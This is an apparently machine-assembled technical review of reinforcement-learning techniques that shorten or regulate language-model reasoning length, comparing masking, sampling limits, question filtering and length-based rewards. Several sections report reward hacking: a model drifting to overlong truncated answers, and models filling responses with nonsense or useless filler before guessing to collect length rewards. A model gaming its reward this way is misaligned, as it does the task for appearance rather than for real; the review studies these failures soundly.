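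Researchers disagree about whether a tight training limit permanently reduces what a model can do when given more tokens. In the Skywork report, training at 8,000 tokens cut the average answer on AIME 2024 from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 and left accuracy at a 32,000-token limit about the same. Later stages with higher limits then raised both length and accuracy. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found a lasting drawback. Its models became more accurate near their training limit but gained less from additional tokens. Forcing a model trained at 4,000 tokens to keep reasoning did not help on AIME, even with 64,000 tokens, but added 2.7 points on a science test and 5.0 on a programming test.

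The paper concludes that training had compressed the model's reasoning rather than just teaching it to stop early. But the forcing added only about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens out of 64,000. The Skywork results also suggest that further training at a higher limit could recover the ability, a possibility that forcing cannot test.

### Leaving failures out of the update

A truncated answer might have been right with more tokens, so some developers mask such answers, neither rewarding nor punishing them. Wu and colleagues tested four kinds of masking with 24 rollouts per question, a target of 4,000 tokens and a sampling limit of 16,000. In the table, "long" means longer than the target.

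| Masked answers | Right, short | Right, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Short answers, stable training |
| All wrong | 1 | 0 | masked | masked | Length collapse |
| Long right and short wrong | 1 | masked | masked | 0 | Similar to the row above |
| All long | 1 | masked | 0 | masked | Overlong answers, nearly all wrong |
| Long right | 1 | masked | 0 | 0 | Longer answers, higher accuracy |

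In the two collapsing runs, every answer with a reward of 1 was short and every answer with a reward of 0 was long, so length alone was enough to separate them. Because the update did not penalize short wrong answers, the model could shorten its answers by dropping its reasoning. When Wu and colleagues masked all wrong answers, the collapse came after about 400 steps.

Masking all long answers caused the opposite problem, and after about 200 steps the model began to write overlong answers. Wrong answers within the limit still received negative advantages but those past it did not, so training favoured running past the limit on questions the model usually got wrong. Wu and colleagues note that the model did not collapse, although almost all of its overlong answers were wrong.

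The Skywork report describes the same drift in a 7-billion-parameter model and calls it a form of reward hacking. Accuracy among finished answers kept rising, but the model finished fewer answers and its overall training accuracy fell. How far it drifted depended on when the program applied the mask. For example, a group might contain one right answer, one wrong answer and two truncated ones.

| Truncated answers | Advantage, right | Advantage, wrong | Advantage, each truncated |
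|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Masked after computing the group's mean and standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Masked before computing them | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, the finished answers have a combined advantage of +1.15 and the truncated ones −1.15, so training pushes the model to finish. In the second row, only the +1.15 remains. In the third, the advantages of the finished answers cancel out, so there is no overall push towards finishing. The Skywork results followed this order, with truncation falling fastest without a mask, falling more slowly with the later mask, and rising with the earlier one. All three models reached the same accuracy with 32,000 tokens, so the developers used no mask in their final training.

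*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similar effect in coding models. Length grew faster towards the limit when the researchers masked more of the truncated answers, though it grew about as fast with 30% masked as with all of them masked. Scores rose quickly and then fell. Training was more stable, and ended with higher scores, when they masked a truncated answer only if it met further conditions, such as containing no repeated passages.

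Masking long correct answers (the last row of Wu and colleagues' table) was the only kind of masking that improved on the plain reward. The model was no longer penalized for taking too long to reach a correct answer, while long wrong answers still counted against it. Accuracy rose, but answers also became longer.

### Why sampling at the target length worked best

Wu and colleagues got a better trade-off between accuracy and length without any mask by lowering the sampling limit from 16,000 tokens to the 4,000-token target. This doesn't change any rewards, because a right answer that needs 5,000 tokens earns 0 whether the program cuts it off at 4,000 or lets it finish.

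Lowering the sampling limit shortened the average failed answer from about 6,000 tokens to 4,000, while successful answers stayed about the same length. Wu and colleagues think this weakens the false association between being short and being right. With per-token averaging, a failure of 10,000 tokens also has 2.5 times the total weight of one that stops at 4,000. Because text beyond 4,000 tokens never enters the update, training doesn't directly discourage the later parts of long solutions, which the model may still need when a user allows 32,000 tokens.

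The lower limit also reduces the compute needed for training, since the program doesn't generate text that would earn no reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer truncation to penalties that need complete answers.

### Easy questions, hard questions and more rollouts

Wu and colleagues had the model attempt each training question eight times, then classed the questions it got right more than half the time as easy and the rest as hard. Training on the easy set was stable and gave about the same accuracy as training on all the questions, even on AIME 2025. Training on the hard set led to length collapse and much lower scores. The same pattern appeared with a target of 8,000 tokens and with a sampling limit of 4,000.

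One of their examples asks for the area covered by a disk of radius 1 as its centre moves along a segment of length 5. The shape is a 5 × 2 rectangle with a half-disk at each end, so the area is 10 + π, or about 13. The model trained on hard questions gave only the area of the disk, about 3, and didn't check it. The model trained on easy questions found 13 and repeated the calculation before answering.

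On hard questions, the few groups that affect training often contain a single right answer, which must be short to count, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies its advantage. One right answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of seven right answers among eight gets +0.38, so a lucky guess on a hard question changes the model much more than a sound solution to an easy one. This explanation from Wu and colleagues fits better than their other one, that the length penalty on wrong answers dominates training on hard questions. The other can't be quite right, because a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 at any length, and a group of only wrong answers has no effect.

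Sampling more rollouts per question makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. If the model solves a question within the limit 10% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one success 57% of the time, and a group of 24 does so 92% of the time. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of rollouts from 8 to 24, answers reached the same final length sooner, and average accuracy in mathematics ended higher. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed, so the model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve. The gain was small on programming problems. These comparisons match runs by training step, but a group of 24 takes three times as much sampling per step, so the advantage would be smaller at equal compute.

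Reusing rollouts from older versions of the model sped up training further. But in the most extreme setting, the model chose tokens much more randomly after about 400 steps, and its correct answers started getting longer again. Wu and colleagues advise against this for larger models.

Liu, Dong and colleagues instead dealt with rare successes by keeping only questions with mixed results. At the start of their training, all 16 answers to about half the questions earned nothing, mostly because they ran past the limit. The team replaced these groups, along with those in which every answer earned full marks. This filter can still keep questions that Wu and colleagues would count as easy, since a question the model solves 60% of the time is easy by their standard and usually gives mixed results. As the model learned to write less, the filter also let in harder questions.

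Liu, Dong and colleagues made two other changes. They computed the standard deviation over the whole batch, which prevents one rare success from getting such a large advantage, and they loosened the clipping limit on increases in a token's probability. That limit had mostly affected uncommon words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers shrank from 7,747 tokens to 2,405 on average, and accuracy rose on all five tests, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. The researchers conclude that the training algorithm matters more than the shape of the length penalty. When they applied the same three changes to training with Laser and other penalties, none did clearly better than truncation.

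### ThinkPrune: tightening the limit in stages

If a limit is far below a model's usual length, most answers fail at first. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore lowered the limit in three rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. They used the truncation reward, cut answers off at the limit, and stated the limit in the prompt. After each round, they considered the saved versions that had lost no more than a tenth of the original accuracy on older AIME problems, and chose the one with the shortest answers. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests, with tokens in brackets.

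| Model | Original | 2,000 tokens directly | 4,000, 3,000, then 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B | 56.8% (10,355) | 56.9% (4,650) | 57.4% (3,574) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7% (5,914) | 61.7% (3,429) | 63.2% (3,370) |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% (8,763) | 82.7% (4,824) | 82.4% (4,494) |

Tightening the limit in stages helped both small models, although three rounds also gave them more training than one. It did not help QwQ-32B, whose accuracy on AIME 2024 fell sharply once its answers were shorter than a certain length.

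The first two rows also give reason for caution about the claim that a limit can raise accuracy. The distilled model, which had learned only by imitation, gained slightly under the limit, while DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, the same model after further reinforcement learning, lost 2.5 points even with the staged limits. Some of the distilled model's gain may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general, which made up for the accuracy lost to the limit. The same caution applies to the main results of Liu, Dong and colleagues, which are on distilled models. When they trained a stronger 8-billion-parameter model with a 6,000-token limit, its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They recovered the loss by scaling down the largest weight changes from training and adding only those to the original model.

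Models trained with ThinkPrune often exceeded their training limit when allowed more tokens. The distilled model trained directly with a 2,000-token limit still averaged 7,574 tokens on AIME 2024. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that it could still reason at length about hard problems. It may also mean that training had little effect on problems the model never solved within the limit, since every response sampled for them earned zero reward.

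They also counted certain words in the distilled model's solutions to MATH-500 problems. Per 1,000 tokens, words of hesitation and self-correction became much rarer, words of verification slightly rarer, and words of calculation slightly more common. But the answers were less than half as long as before, so each contained less than half as many verification words. Deliberation depth probably fell too, even though accuracy on this test did not.

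Other developers have instead raised the limit during training. The Skywork developers compared a run whose limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens with one that used 16,000 throughout. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, but the first took about 100 fewer hours to train. *SIRI* (2025) alternates between tightening and loosening the limit, on the hypothesis that each tight phase removes repetition and leaves room for new reasoning in the next loose one. An adaptive limit was less successful. Wu and colleagues set the limit for a small Qwen3 model so that the longest 10% of correct answers always failed. The model did better with 4,000 tokens at test time, but no better or slightly worse with 32,000, and training was less steady.

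The starting limit also matters. The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for robots, compared limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The lowest clearly hurt complex reasoning, and the highest gave the best results with only moderately longer answers.

### From 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues applied their recommendations to Qwen3 models, using easy questions, 24 rollouts and a sampling limit at or slightly above the target. The table shows AIME 2025 results before and after training. The last row comes from the project page, where Wu and colleagues also suggest starting with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and raising it if answers shrink too fast.

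| Qwen3 model | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.3% → 24.6% | 26.7% → 36.7% | 14,900 → 8,900 |
| 1.7B | 35.0% → 38.8% | 60.0% → 60.0% | 17,700 → 11,200 |
| 4B Instruct | 45.4% → 46.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 9,100 → 4,800 |
| 4B Thinking | 75.8% → 76.3% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 20,900 → 16,000 |
| 8B | 65.8% → 67.1% | 86.7% → 83.3% | 17,900 → 12,800 |
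| 30B Instruct | 60.8% → 60.8% | 83.3% → 76.7% | 6,900 → 5,100 |
| 30B Thinking | 84.2% → 86.3% | 96.7% → 96.7% | 17,300 → 14,800 |

Average accuracy never fell, but three of the larger models solved fewer problems in at least one attempt than they had before training. Each drop was only one or two of the test's 30 problems, so it could be chance. If the drops are real, training made the models more consistent but left them unable to solve a few problems that they had previously solved only occasionally.

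These runs support the combined recipe on larger models, but not each finding behind it. Wu and colleagues' comparisons of masks, question difficulty and rollout numbers, and the change in ranking between test limits, all come from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Of these findings, only the drift towards overlong answers has a close match in a larger model, from the Skywork experiments. The Qwen3 models also had much looser limits. The 30B Instruct model's target was 8,000 tokens, longer than its average answer on AIME 2025 before training, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter model started with a target of 4,000 tokens and rollouts averaging 6,000.

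## Choosing which answers the model learns from: DAPO and GFPO

Masking truncated answers changed how long models wrote even though the reward stayed the same. Developers can also select training data by dropping whole questions, or by sampling many answers to a question and training on only a few of them.

### Questions with all right or all wrong answers

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned −1. Each step used 512 questions with 16 rollouts per question.

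Fatemi and colleagues derived that when k of N answers are right, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of √((N − k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(N − k)). If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero.

As the model improves, it gets all 16 answers right on more and more questions. If 40% of the 512 questions have uniform results, only 307 contribute to the update, which makes the update smaller and noisier. Yu and colleagues therefore used dynamic sampling, in which the program replaces these questions with new ones until the batch has 512 questions with mixed results. At the same 40% rate, it has to sample answers to about 853 questions to fill the batch.

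A question whose answers all have zero advantage can still affect training if the loss contains something besides the reward, such as GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, which DAPO omits. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO with this penalty to train a small model on four problems it never solved. Its outputs soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short outputs incur less of the penalty.

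The filter can lengthen responses, as it did for Liu, Dong and colleagues, even though it doesn't use length. It removes the easiest questions, which tend to have short answers.

### A penalty that rises near the limit

Yu and colleagues first treated truncated answers as failures, then tried masking them, and also designed a penalty that rises gradually. For an answer of ℓ tokens, they add the following to the reward:

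- if ℓ ≤ 16,384: 0
- if 16,384 < ℓ ≤ 20,480: (16,384 − ℓ) / 4,096
- if ℓ > 20,480: −1

Generation stops at 20,480 tokens, so the penalty reaches −1 just as the program cuts the answer off.

| Length in tokens | Length term | Total if right | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 or fewer | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

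A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, whatever their lengths, and running 41 tokens past 16,384 costs only about 0.01.

The penalty also applies to wrong answers. When the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, dividing by the standard deviation would magnify even a small penalty. Dynamic sampling prevents this by discarding such groups, which it identifies by counting right answers rather than comparing total rewards.

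Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + masking of truncated answers | 36% |
| + looser clipping of probability increases | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + per-token averaging | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, but it was added last, and the gain might have been different without the other changes. Masking and the length penalty deal with the same problem, and the published algorithm has no masking step, so the penalty may have replaced the mask. The final score exceeded the 47% that DeepSeek had reached with the same base model, in half as many training steps. Responses grew longer overall during training, though not steadily. These changes were meant to make training stable and accurate, and the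 penalty does not affect answers below 16,384 tokens.

Later experiments suggest that the value of masking depends on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but at 32,000 a model trained without it wrote shorter answers and scored higher. *Tricks or Traps?* also found a clear benefit at 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 masking made responses longer and helped little. Masking avoids penalizing the many sound solutions that a low limit cuts off. At a high limit, most truncated answers are unproductive, so masking them removes a useful penalty.

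*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* masks answers selectively. It checks each answer for repetition by comparing its last 128 tokens with the 128 before them, then masks a random share of the answers that qualify. Masking a larger share made the model's responses less diverse.

Length can also change under DAPO for reasons unrelated to rewards or selection. When Nohara and colleagues followed DAPO's practice of making 16 updates from each batch of rollouts, a small Qwen3 base model's responses became shorter and its scores fell. With one update per batch, responses grew longer and scores stayed stable. They attribute the difference partly to a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed by the sampling software and by the training software.

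### Training on the shortest answers

In *Sample More to Think Less*, Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) used selection to shorten answers. Their method, Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), samples G answers to each question, ranks them and keeps the top k. It applies GRPO's advantage formula within this subset and gives all other answers an advantage of zero. One version keeps the shortest answers, whether or not they are correct, and another keeps those with the highest ratio of reward to length.

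The table shows a group of eight answers, of which GFPO keeps four. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1.

| Length in tokens | Result | Reward per 1,000 tokens | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, four shortest | Advantage, four best ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | wrong | −1.00 | −0.77 | −1 | 0 |
| 2,000 | right | +0.50 | +1.29 | +1 | +0.58 |
| 3,000 | right | +0.33 | +1.29 | +1 | +0.58 |
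| 4,000 | wrong | −0.25 | −0.77 | −1 | 0 |
| 5,000 | wrong | −0.20 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| 6,000 | right | +0.17 | +1.29 | 0 | +0.58 |
| 8,000 | wrong | −0.13 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | wrong | −0.10 | −0.77 | 0 | −1.73 |

Keeping the shortest answers stops training from reinforcing the correct 6,000-token answer, but also from discouraging the three longest failures. Ranking by reward per token places the longest failure above the shorter ones, because a negative reward divided by a large length is close to zero. The longest failure therefore stays in the group and gets the strongest penalty.

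Shrivastava and colleagues tested GFPO on Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model that had learned to reason by imitation. They trained it for 100 steps on mathematics problems and compared the results with those from the same training using plain GRPO and eight answers per question. The table gives averages over five tests in mathematics, science and programming. The last column shows the share of GRPO's increase in length that GFPO avoided.

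| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Share of increase avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 9,500 | – |
| GRPO | 72.1% | 13,000 | 0% |
| Shortest 6 of 8 | 72.7% | 12,900 | 5% |
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 73.4% | 12,000 | 30% |
| Shortest 4 of 16 | 72.0% | 11,500 | 44% |
| Shortest 4 of 24 | 72.3% | 11,000 | 58% |
| Best ratio, 8 of 16 | 71.7% | 10,200 | 80% |

The percentages in the last column measure how much of the increase in length was avoided, so they are larger than the reduction in answer length a user would see. Keeping the shortest 4 of 24 answers avoided 58% of the increase, but made answers only about 15% shorter than with GRPO. Ranking by reward per token made them about 22% shorter.

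Keeping six of eight answers barely shortened the responses, so the method needs extra samples to choose from. Another version kept four of 16 answers to easy questions and eight of 16 to hard ones. It avoided 46% of the increase in length, with an average accuracy of 72.9%.

Shrivastava and colleagues report no statistically significant loss of accuracy. But on AIME 2025, all nine GFPO settings scored below GRPO, by 1.6 to 3.9 points, and with only 30 problems, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. They also didn't train GRPO with 16 or 24 answers per question, so some of GFPO's accuracy may come from sampling more answers.

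To see what the model had stopped writing, they used GPT-4o to label each sentence in its AIME 2025 responses. GRPO had increased verification from 1,900 tokens before training to 3,100. The model trained with GFPO on the shortest 8 of 24 answers wrote 2,300 tokens of verification. In one example, the GRPO model calculated the area of the same triangle six times, while the model trained on reward per token calculated it once. Some of the verification that GFPO removed was therefore repetition, though the token counts don't show whether useful checks disappeared too.

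### A failed replication

In 2026, Nohara and colleagues trained two small models on the shortest 8 of every 16 answers, and the models wrote longer responses than they did without this filter. Responses seemed shorter early in training only because the software calculated average length after removing the longest answers.

Nohara and colleagues suspect that the filter removes long wrong answers that training would otherwise have discouraged. The group of eight answers above shows how this can happen. In the simplified stopping model used earlier for Ring-Zero, with equal weight on every token, the eight GRPO advantages add up to a push of +1.54 toward shorter answers. Keeping only the four shortest answers reduces the total to exactly zero, while keeping the four with the best ratios raises it to +2.25. If the long answers had been right, GRPO would have pushed toward longer answers, and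 removing the long ones would have reduced that pressure.

One of the two models was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In Fatemi and colleagues' measurements, its wrong answers to MATH-500 problems averaged 11,519 tokens and its right ones 3,518, so discarding long answers would mostly discard wrong ones. This can't fully explain the different outcomes, because the GRPO-trained Phi-4 model's longer answers were also more likely to be wrong on most AIME 2025 questions.

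Shrivastava and colleagues also used a reward that already penalized correct answers for their length, while Nohara and colleagues had switched off such penalties. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the penalty for drifting from a reference model, which Nohara and colleagues had removed, and say that their shortest-answer version depends on it to make late tokens less likely. GFPO's results with Phi-4 may therefore depend on the reward and the drift penalty as much as on the filter.

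### Unsolvable and occasionally solvable questions

Fatemi and colleagues argue that training a model on questions it never solves makes its responses longer, while training it on questions it sometimes solves makes them shorter. Their argument is mainly about PPO, whose second network re-estimates the score after each token.

Let R be the final reward minus the network's last estimate before the reward arrives. PPO assigns R to the last token and passes it backward, multiplying it by a factor λ at each earlier token. With the common setting λ = 0.95, a token 20 places before the end gets 0.36R, and one 100 places before the end gets less than 0.01R. These shares add up to about 20R. PPO averages over the T tokens in the answer, so

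average loss ≈ −20R / T

If R = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000, so longer wrong answers have a lower loss. For right answers, R is positive and the loss is negative, so shorter answers have a lower loss.

This doesn't quite prove the claim, because an update changes the probabilities of tokens in answers the model has already written, but not the length of those answers. But the way PPO distributes R supports the same conclusion. Nearly all the punishment for a wrong answer falls on its last few dozen tokens, including the end marker, so the model becomes less likely to stop. A right answer makes stopping more likely. This reasoning doesn't apply to GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

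The argument assumes that λ is below 1, that the network's estimates change little from one token to the next, and that R has the same sign as the reward. If the network learned to predict −0.5 on an unsolvable question, R would be zero and the pressure toward longer answers would disappear. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the estimates never reach that value, because a penalty keeps the network close to its earlier versions. The argument is weaker for questions the model sometimes solves, since a model that succeeds once in five attempts still fails four times for every success.

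To test the claim, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Responses became shorter as accuracy rose on all three sets, with both PPO and GRPO. The PPO argument doesn't cover GRPO, so part of the shortening probably has a simpler cause, such as this model's wrong answers being much longer than its correct ones.

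They then trained two distilled models with PPO on eight problems from the MATH training set. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets. MMLU-STEM is a set of multiple-choice questions in science and engineering.

| Test | 1.5B, before | 1.5B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% (4,842) | 81.0% (1,965) | 92.9% (3,718) | 90.3% (2,041) |
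| AIME 2024 | 32.5% (12,104) | 30.0% (6,752) | 53.3% (10,510) | 51.7% (6,632) |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% (7,847) | 69.4% (2,936) | 89.4% (5,674) | 88.1% (3,220) |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% (2,597) | 53.1% (821) | 50.7% (1,093) | 58.1% (701) |

Training on only eight problems cut response length by 36% to 68%. Fatemi and colleagues say that accuracy held steady or improved, but it fell by 1 to 3 points on every mathematics test, and only MMLU-STEM raised the averages. The reward penalised the model for leaving its answer unboxed, so some of the gain on MMLU-STEM may reflect better formatting. Fatemi and colleagues also chose checkpoints with short responses and reasonable accuracy, which favours their result on length.

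### Keeping easy questions

Filtering out easy questions leaves the model to practise on problems that need long solutions. In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) therefore trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on a high proportion of moderately easy problems. They removed questions that the model solved in all 16 attempts but kept many that it nearly always solved. They limited answers to 16,000 tokens and added no other length penalty. A second stage used harder problems with the same limit.

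Average length over six tests fell from 11,491 tokens to 6,270 after the first stage and 5,712 after the second. Average accuracy rose from 61.7% to 63.9% and then 68.6%. But the gain comes entirely from a set of very hard olympiad problems, on which the original model averaged nearly 30,000 tokens and scored 4.6%. Without that test, average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 69.6%, then rose to 72.8%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.0% in the first stage, then recovered to 70.0%.

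The token limit may have caused much of the shortening that Bounhar and colleagues attribute to easy problems. They think easy problems train the model to be brief because most of the reward comes from short, successful answers. But when 15 of 16 answers are right, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of only +0.26, while the single failure gets −3.87. If the failure ran into the limit, training strongly discourages answers like it, and the limit cut off more than 15% of answers at the start. A run with the same limit but without the easy problems would have separated the two effects.

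### What selection costs

Dynamic sampling and GFPO both generate answers that the model doesn't learn from. GFPO samples 24 answers per question instead of eight, though shorter answers offset part of the extra computation. Shrivastava and colleagues consider this worthwhile because developers train the model once, while users benefit from shorter answers every time they run it.

Yu and colleagues found that dynamic sampling didn't significantly increase total training time. The program has to wait for the longest answers anyway, and the model needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy. *ARC* (2026) describes a harder problem for systems that must fill each batch before updating. The share of usable questions changes during training, so a fixed amount of extra sampling is sometimes wasteful and sometimes too small, which forces another round. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) instead estimates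 how many questions to sample in a single round from the share that were usable in earlier steps.

*LSPO* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2025) adds a further filter. It first discards questions with uniform results, then ranks the rest by average answer length. It keeps the 30% with the shortest answers and those between the 65th and 95th percentiles, on the theory that questions in the middle teach the model less. This increased the computation needed to generate answers by about 60%. When every run was trained for 24 hours, average accuracy on three mathematics tests still improved by 0.7 to 2.4 points across two models and three training algorithms.

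Under a tight token limit, dynamic sampling can also remove hard questions whose solutions all exceed the limit, so the model trains mainly on questions it can already answer briefly.

Selection by length can happen by accident. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) attributes more than 90% of reinforcement-learning time to generating rollouts, much of it spent waiting for a few very long ones. Stopping once enough answers have finished saves time, but those answers tend to be short. ERNIE's developers continue the unfinished answers in later steps and use a buffer designed to keep the training data unbiased. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports the same bias toward short answers when generation and training run at the same time, especially early in training. DeepSeek's system can discard some of the short answers that finish first so that the model doesn't learn to write too little.

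## Rewards for reaching a target length

On some tasks, rewarding only correct answers is enough to make a model stop reasoning. This is less likely in mathematics, where a guessed number is almost never right, but a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time if the two answers are equally common.

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four yes-or-no tasks from Netflix, such as deciding whether a user's query is sensitive. The reward was 1 when the model's answer matched the human annotators' answer and 0 otherwise. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages performance on "yes" and "no" cases so that a model cannot do well by always choosing the more common answer.

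After about 70 steps of GRPO, response length fell sharply. On the query task, responses shrank from about 300 tokens to 170, and macro-F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Before training, the model had scored 0.748 when told to answer without reasoning, so any remaining reasoning no longer seemed to help. Dong and colleagues say the length collapsed toward zero, which overstates a fall to 150–170 tokens.

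They explain that guessing earns the same reward with a fraction of the tokens. But this reward did not penalize tokens, so the saving cannot have driven the change. A better explanation is their other observation, that the model improved faster during training when it answered without reasoning. If the short answers in a group are right more often, GRPO reinforces them. GRPO's division by response length also favours short right answers, but macro-F1 still fell to 0.758 with Dr. GRPO, which omits that division. Such tasks do not always lead to worse results, since Qwen improved on one of the four tasks and Mistral-7B on all of them.

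### From a length bonus to a gated one

Dong and colleagues tried three ways to keep the reasoning. They began with a bonus that rose with length, and the model wrote repetitive nonsense until it reached its limit of 8,192 tokens. They then penalized answers shorter than a target. With r = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, length ℓ, target T and coefficient λ, the reward was

r + λ × min(0, ℓ − T)

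Responses grew smoothly to the target, but the model filled the space with coherent, useless text and then guessed. Their final version pays a length bonus only for right answers:

- right and ℓ < T: 1 + λℓ
- right and ℓ ≥ T: 1
- wrong: 0

The table gives macro-F1, with approximate token counts in brackets, for the query task and for one of the tasks on response quality.

| Training | Query sensitivity | Response quality |
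|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 (300) | 0.539 (280) |
| Right answers only | 0.749 (170) | 0.519 (150) |
| Length bonus | 0.210 (8,192) | 0.185 (8,192) |
| Penalty below the target | 0.760 (990) | 0.525 (950) |
| Length bonus for right answers | 0.851 (980) | 0.572 (960) |

Coin flips would score 0.5 if the labels were evenly split, so a score near 0.2 suggests that many of the nonsense responses never gave a label.

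For example, with T = 1,000 and λ = 0.0005, padding a wrong answer from 200 tokens to 1,000 raises its reward from −0.4 to 0 under the penalty. Under the gated bonus, padding raises the reward only for right answers, so the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers widens from 1.1 at 200 tokens to 1.45 at 900.

Dong and colleagues say that the gate ensures the model uses the extra length to solve the task. The higher scores are consistent with that, but filler followed by a lucky guess also earns the full bonus. The model also wrote three times as much after training as before, so the reward did more than preserve its original reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length at test time would show whether the answers depend on the reasoning's content.

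The formula also differs from the paper's description of it as a cap on the bonus. In the example, a correct answer earns about 1.5 at 999 tokens but only 1 at 1,000 tokens, so the bonus disappears at the target. That would explain why responses settled just below 1,000 tokens.

### Collapse and runaway growth in audio reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) saw response length both collapse and grow uncontrollably in the same model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which they trained on multiple-choice questions about audio clips. When the reward was 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for the required tags, response length fell almost to zero over 400 steps, but accuracy on MMAU, a test covering speech, music and other sounds, rose from 65.2% to 75.2%. A model can therefore stop reasoning and still get much better at its task,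 although it might have improved more by reasoning well.

To encourage that, the researchers rewarded what the reasoning contained. Gemini-3.1-Pro used each audio clip to write criteria for good reasoning about it, then judged which responses met them. For a question about where a clip was recorded, for example, one criterion was whether the response cited sounds that distinguish a field from woods. The program dropped any criterion that all eight responses met or none did.

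A response can meet more criteria by covering more ground, and with this reward alone responses became longer and longer, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens. The full reward therefore includes a charge for length:

0.9 × correct + 0.1 × format + 0.5 × criteria score + 0.15 × (1 − ℓ/256)

An extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.06. If five criteria have equal weight, meeting one more adds 0.1, which offsets the penalty for about 170 tokens. The researchers call 256 tokens the target length, but the reward keeps rising as a response gets shorter than that. Length should settle where the extra tokens needed to meet another criterion would lower the reward more than meeting it would raise it, and in training length did stay within a narrow band.

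On three tests, the criteria raised accuracy by 2.0 to 2.4 points over plain GRPO, and the length penalty added another 0.6 to 1.2 points. But when a weaker model wrote the criteria and judged answers against them, accuracy fell below that of plain GRPO. Unlike a target length, a reward for content encourages relevant writing, but it makes training depend on the quality of the judge.

### The cosine reward and repetition

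In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models to imitate long solutions from another model, then trained them on mathematics with PPO. With a reward of 1 for right answers, responses grew until many hit the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy during training fell.

Their cosine reward makes length count in opposite directions for right and wrong answers. A right answer earns less as it gets longer, and a wrong answer loses less. Half a cosine wave joins the value for an empty answer, r_start, to the value at the maximum length, r_end:

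reward = r_end + ½ × (r_start − r_end) × (1 + cos(πℓ / ℓ_max))

For illustration, the table uses a maximum of 16,000 tokens, with values from 1 to 0.5 for right answers and from −1 to −0.5 for wrong ones.

| Length in tokens | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.93 | −0.93 |
| 8,000 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 12,000 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

An answer that reaches the maximum length gets a separate penalty. In a model based on Llama-3.1-8B, this reward kept length and training accuracy much steadier and improved test scores. When Yeo and colleagues reversed the reward for right answers so that longer ones earned more, length grew explosively.

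Responses also got longer when they lowered the reward for right answers relative to the penalty for wrong ones. They interpret this as learned risk aversion. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering has a positive expected reward when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer earns −3, the threshold rises to 75%, so the model has an incentive to keep working before it answers.

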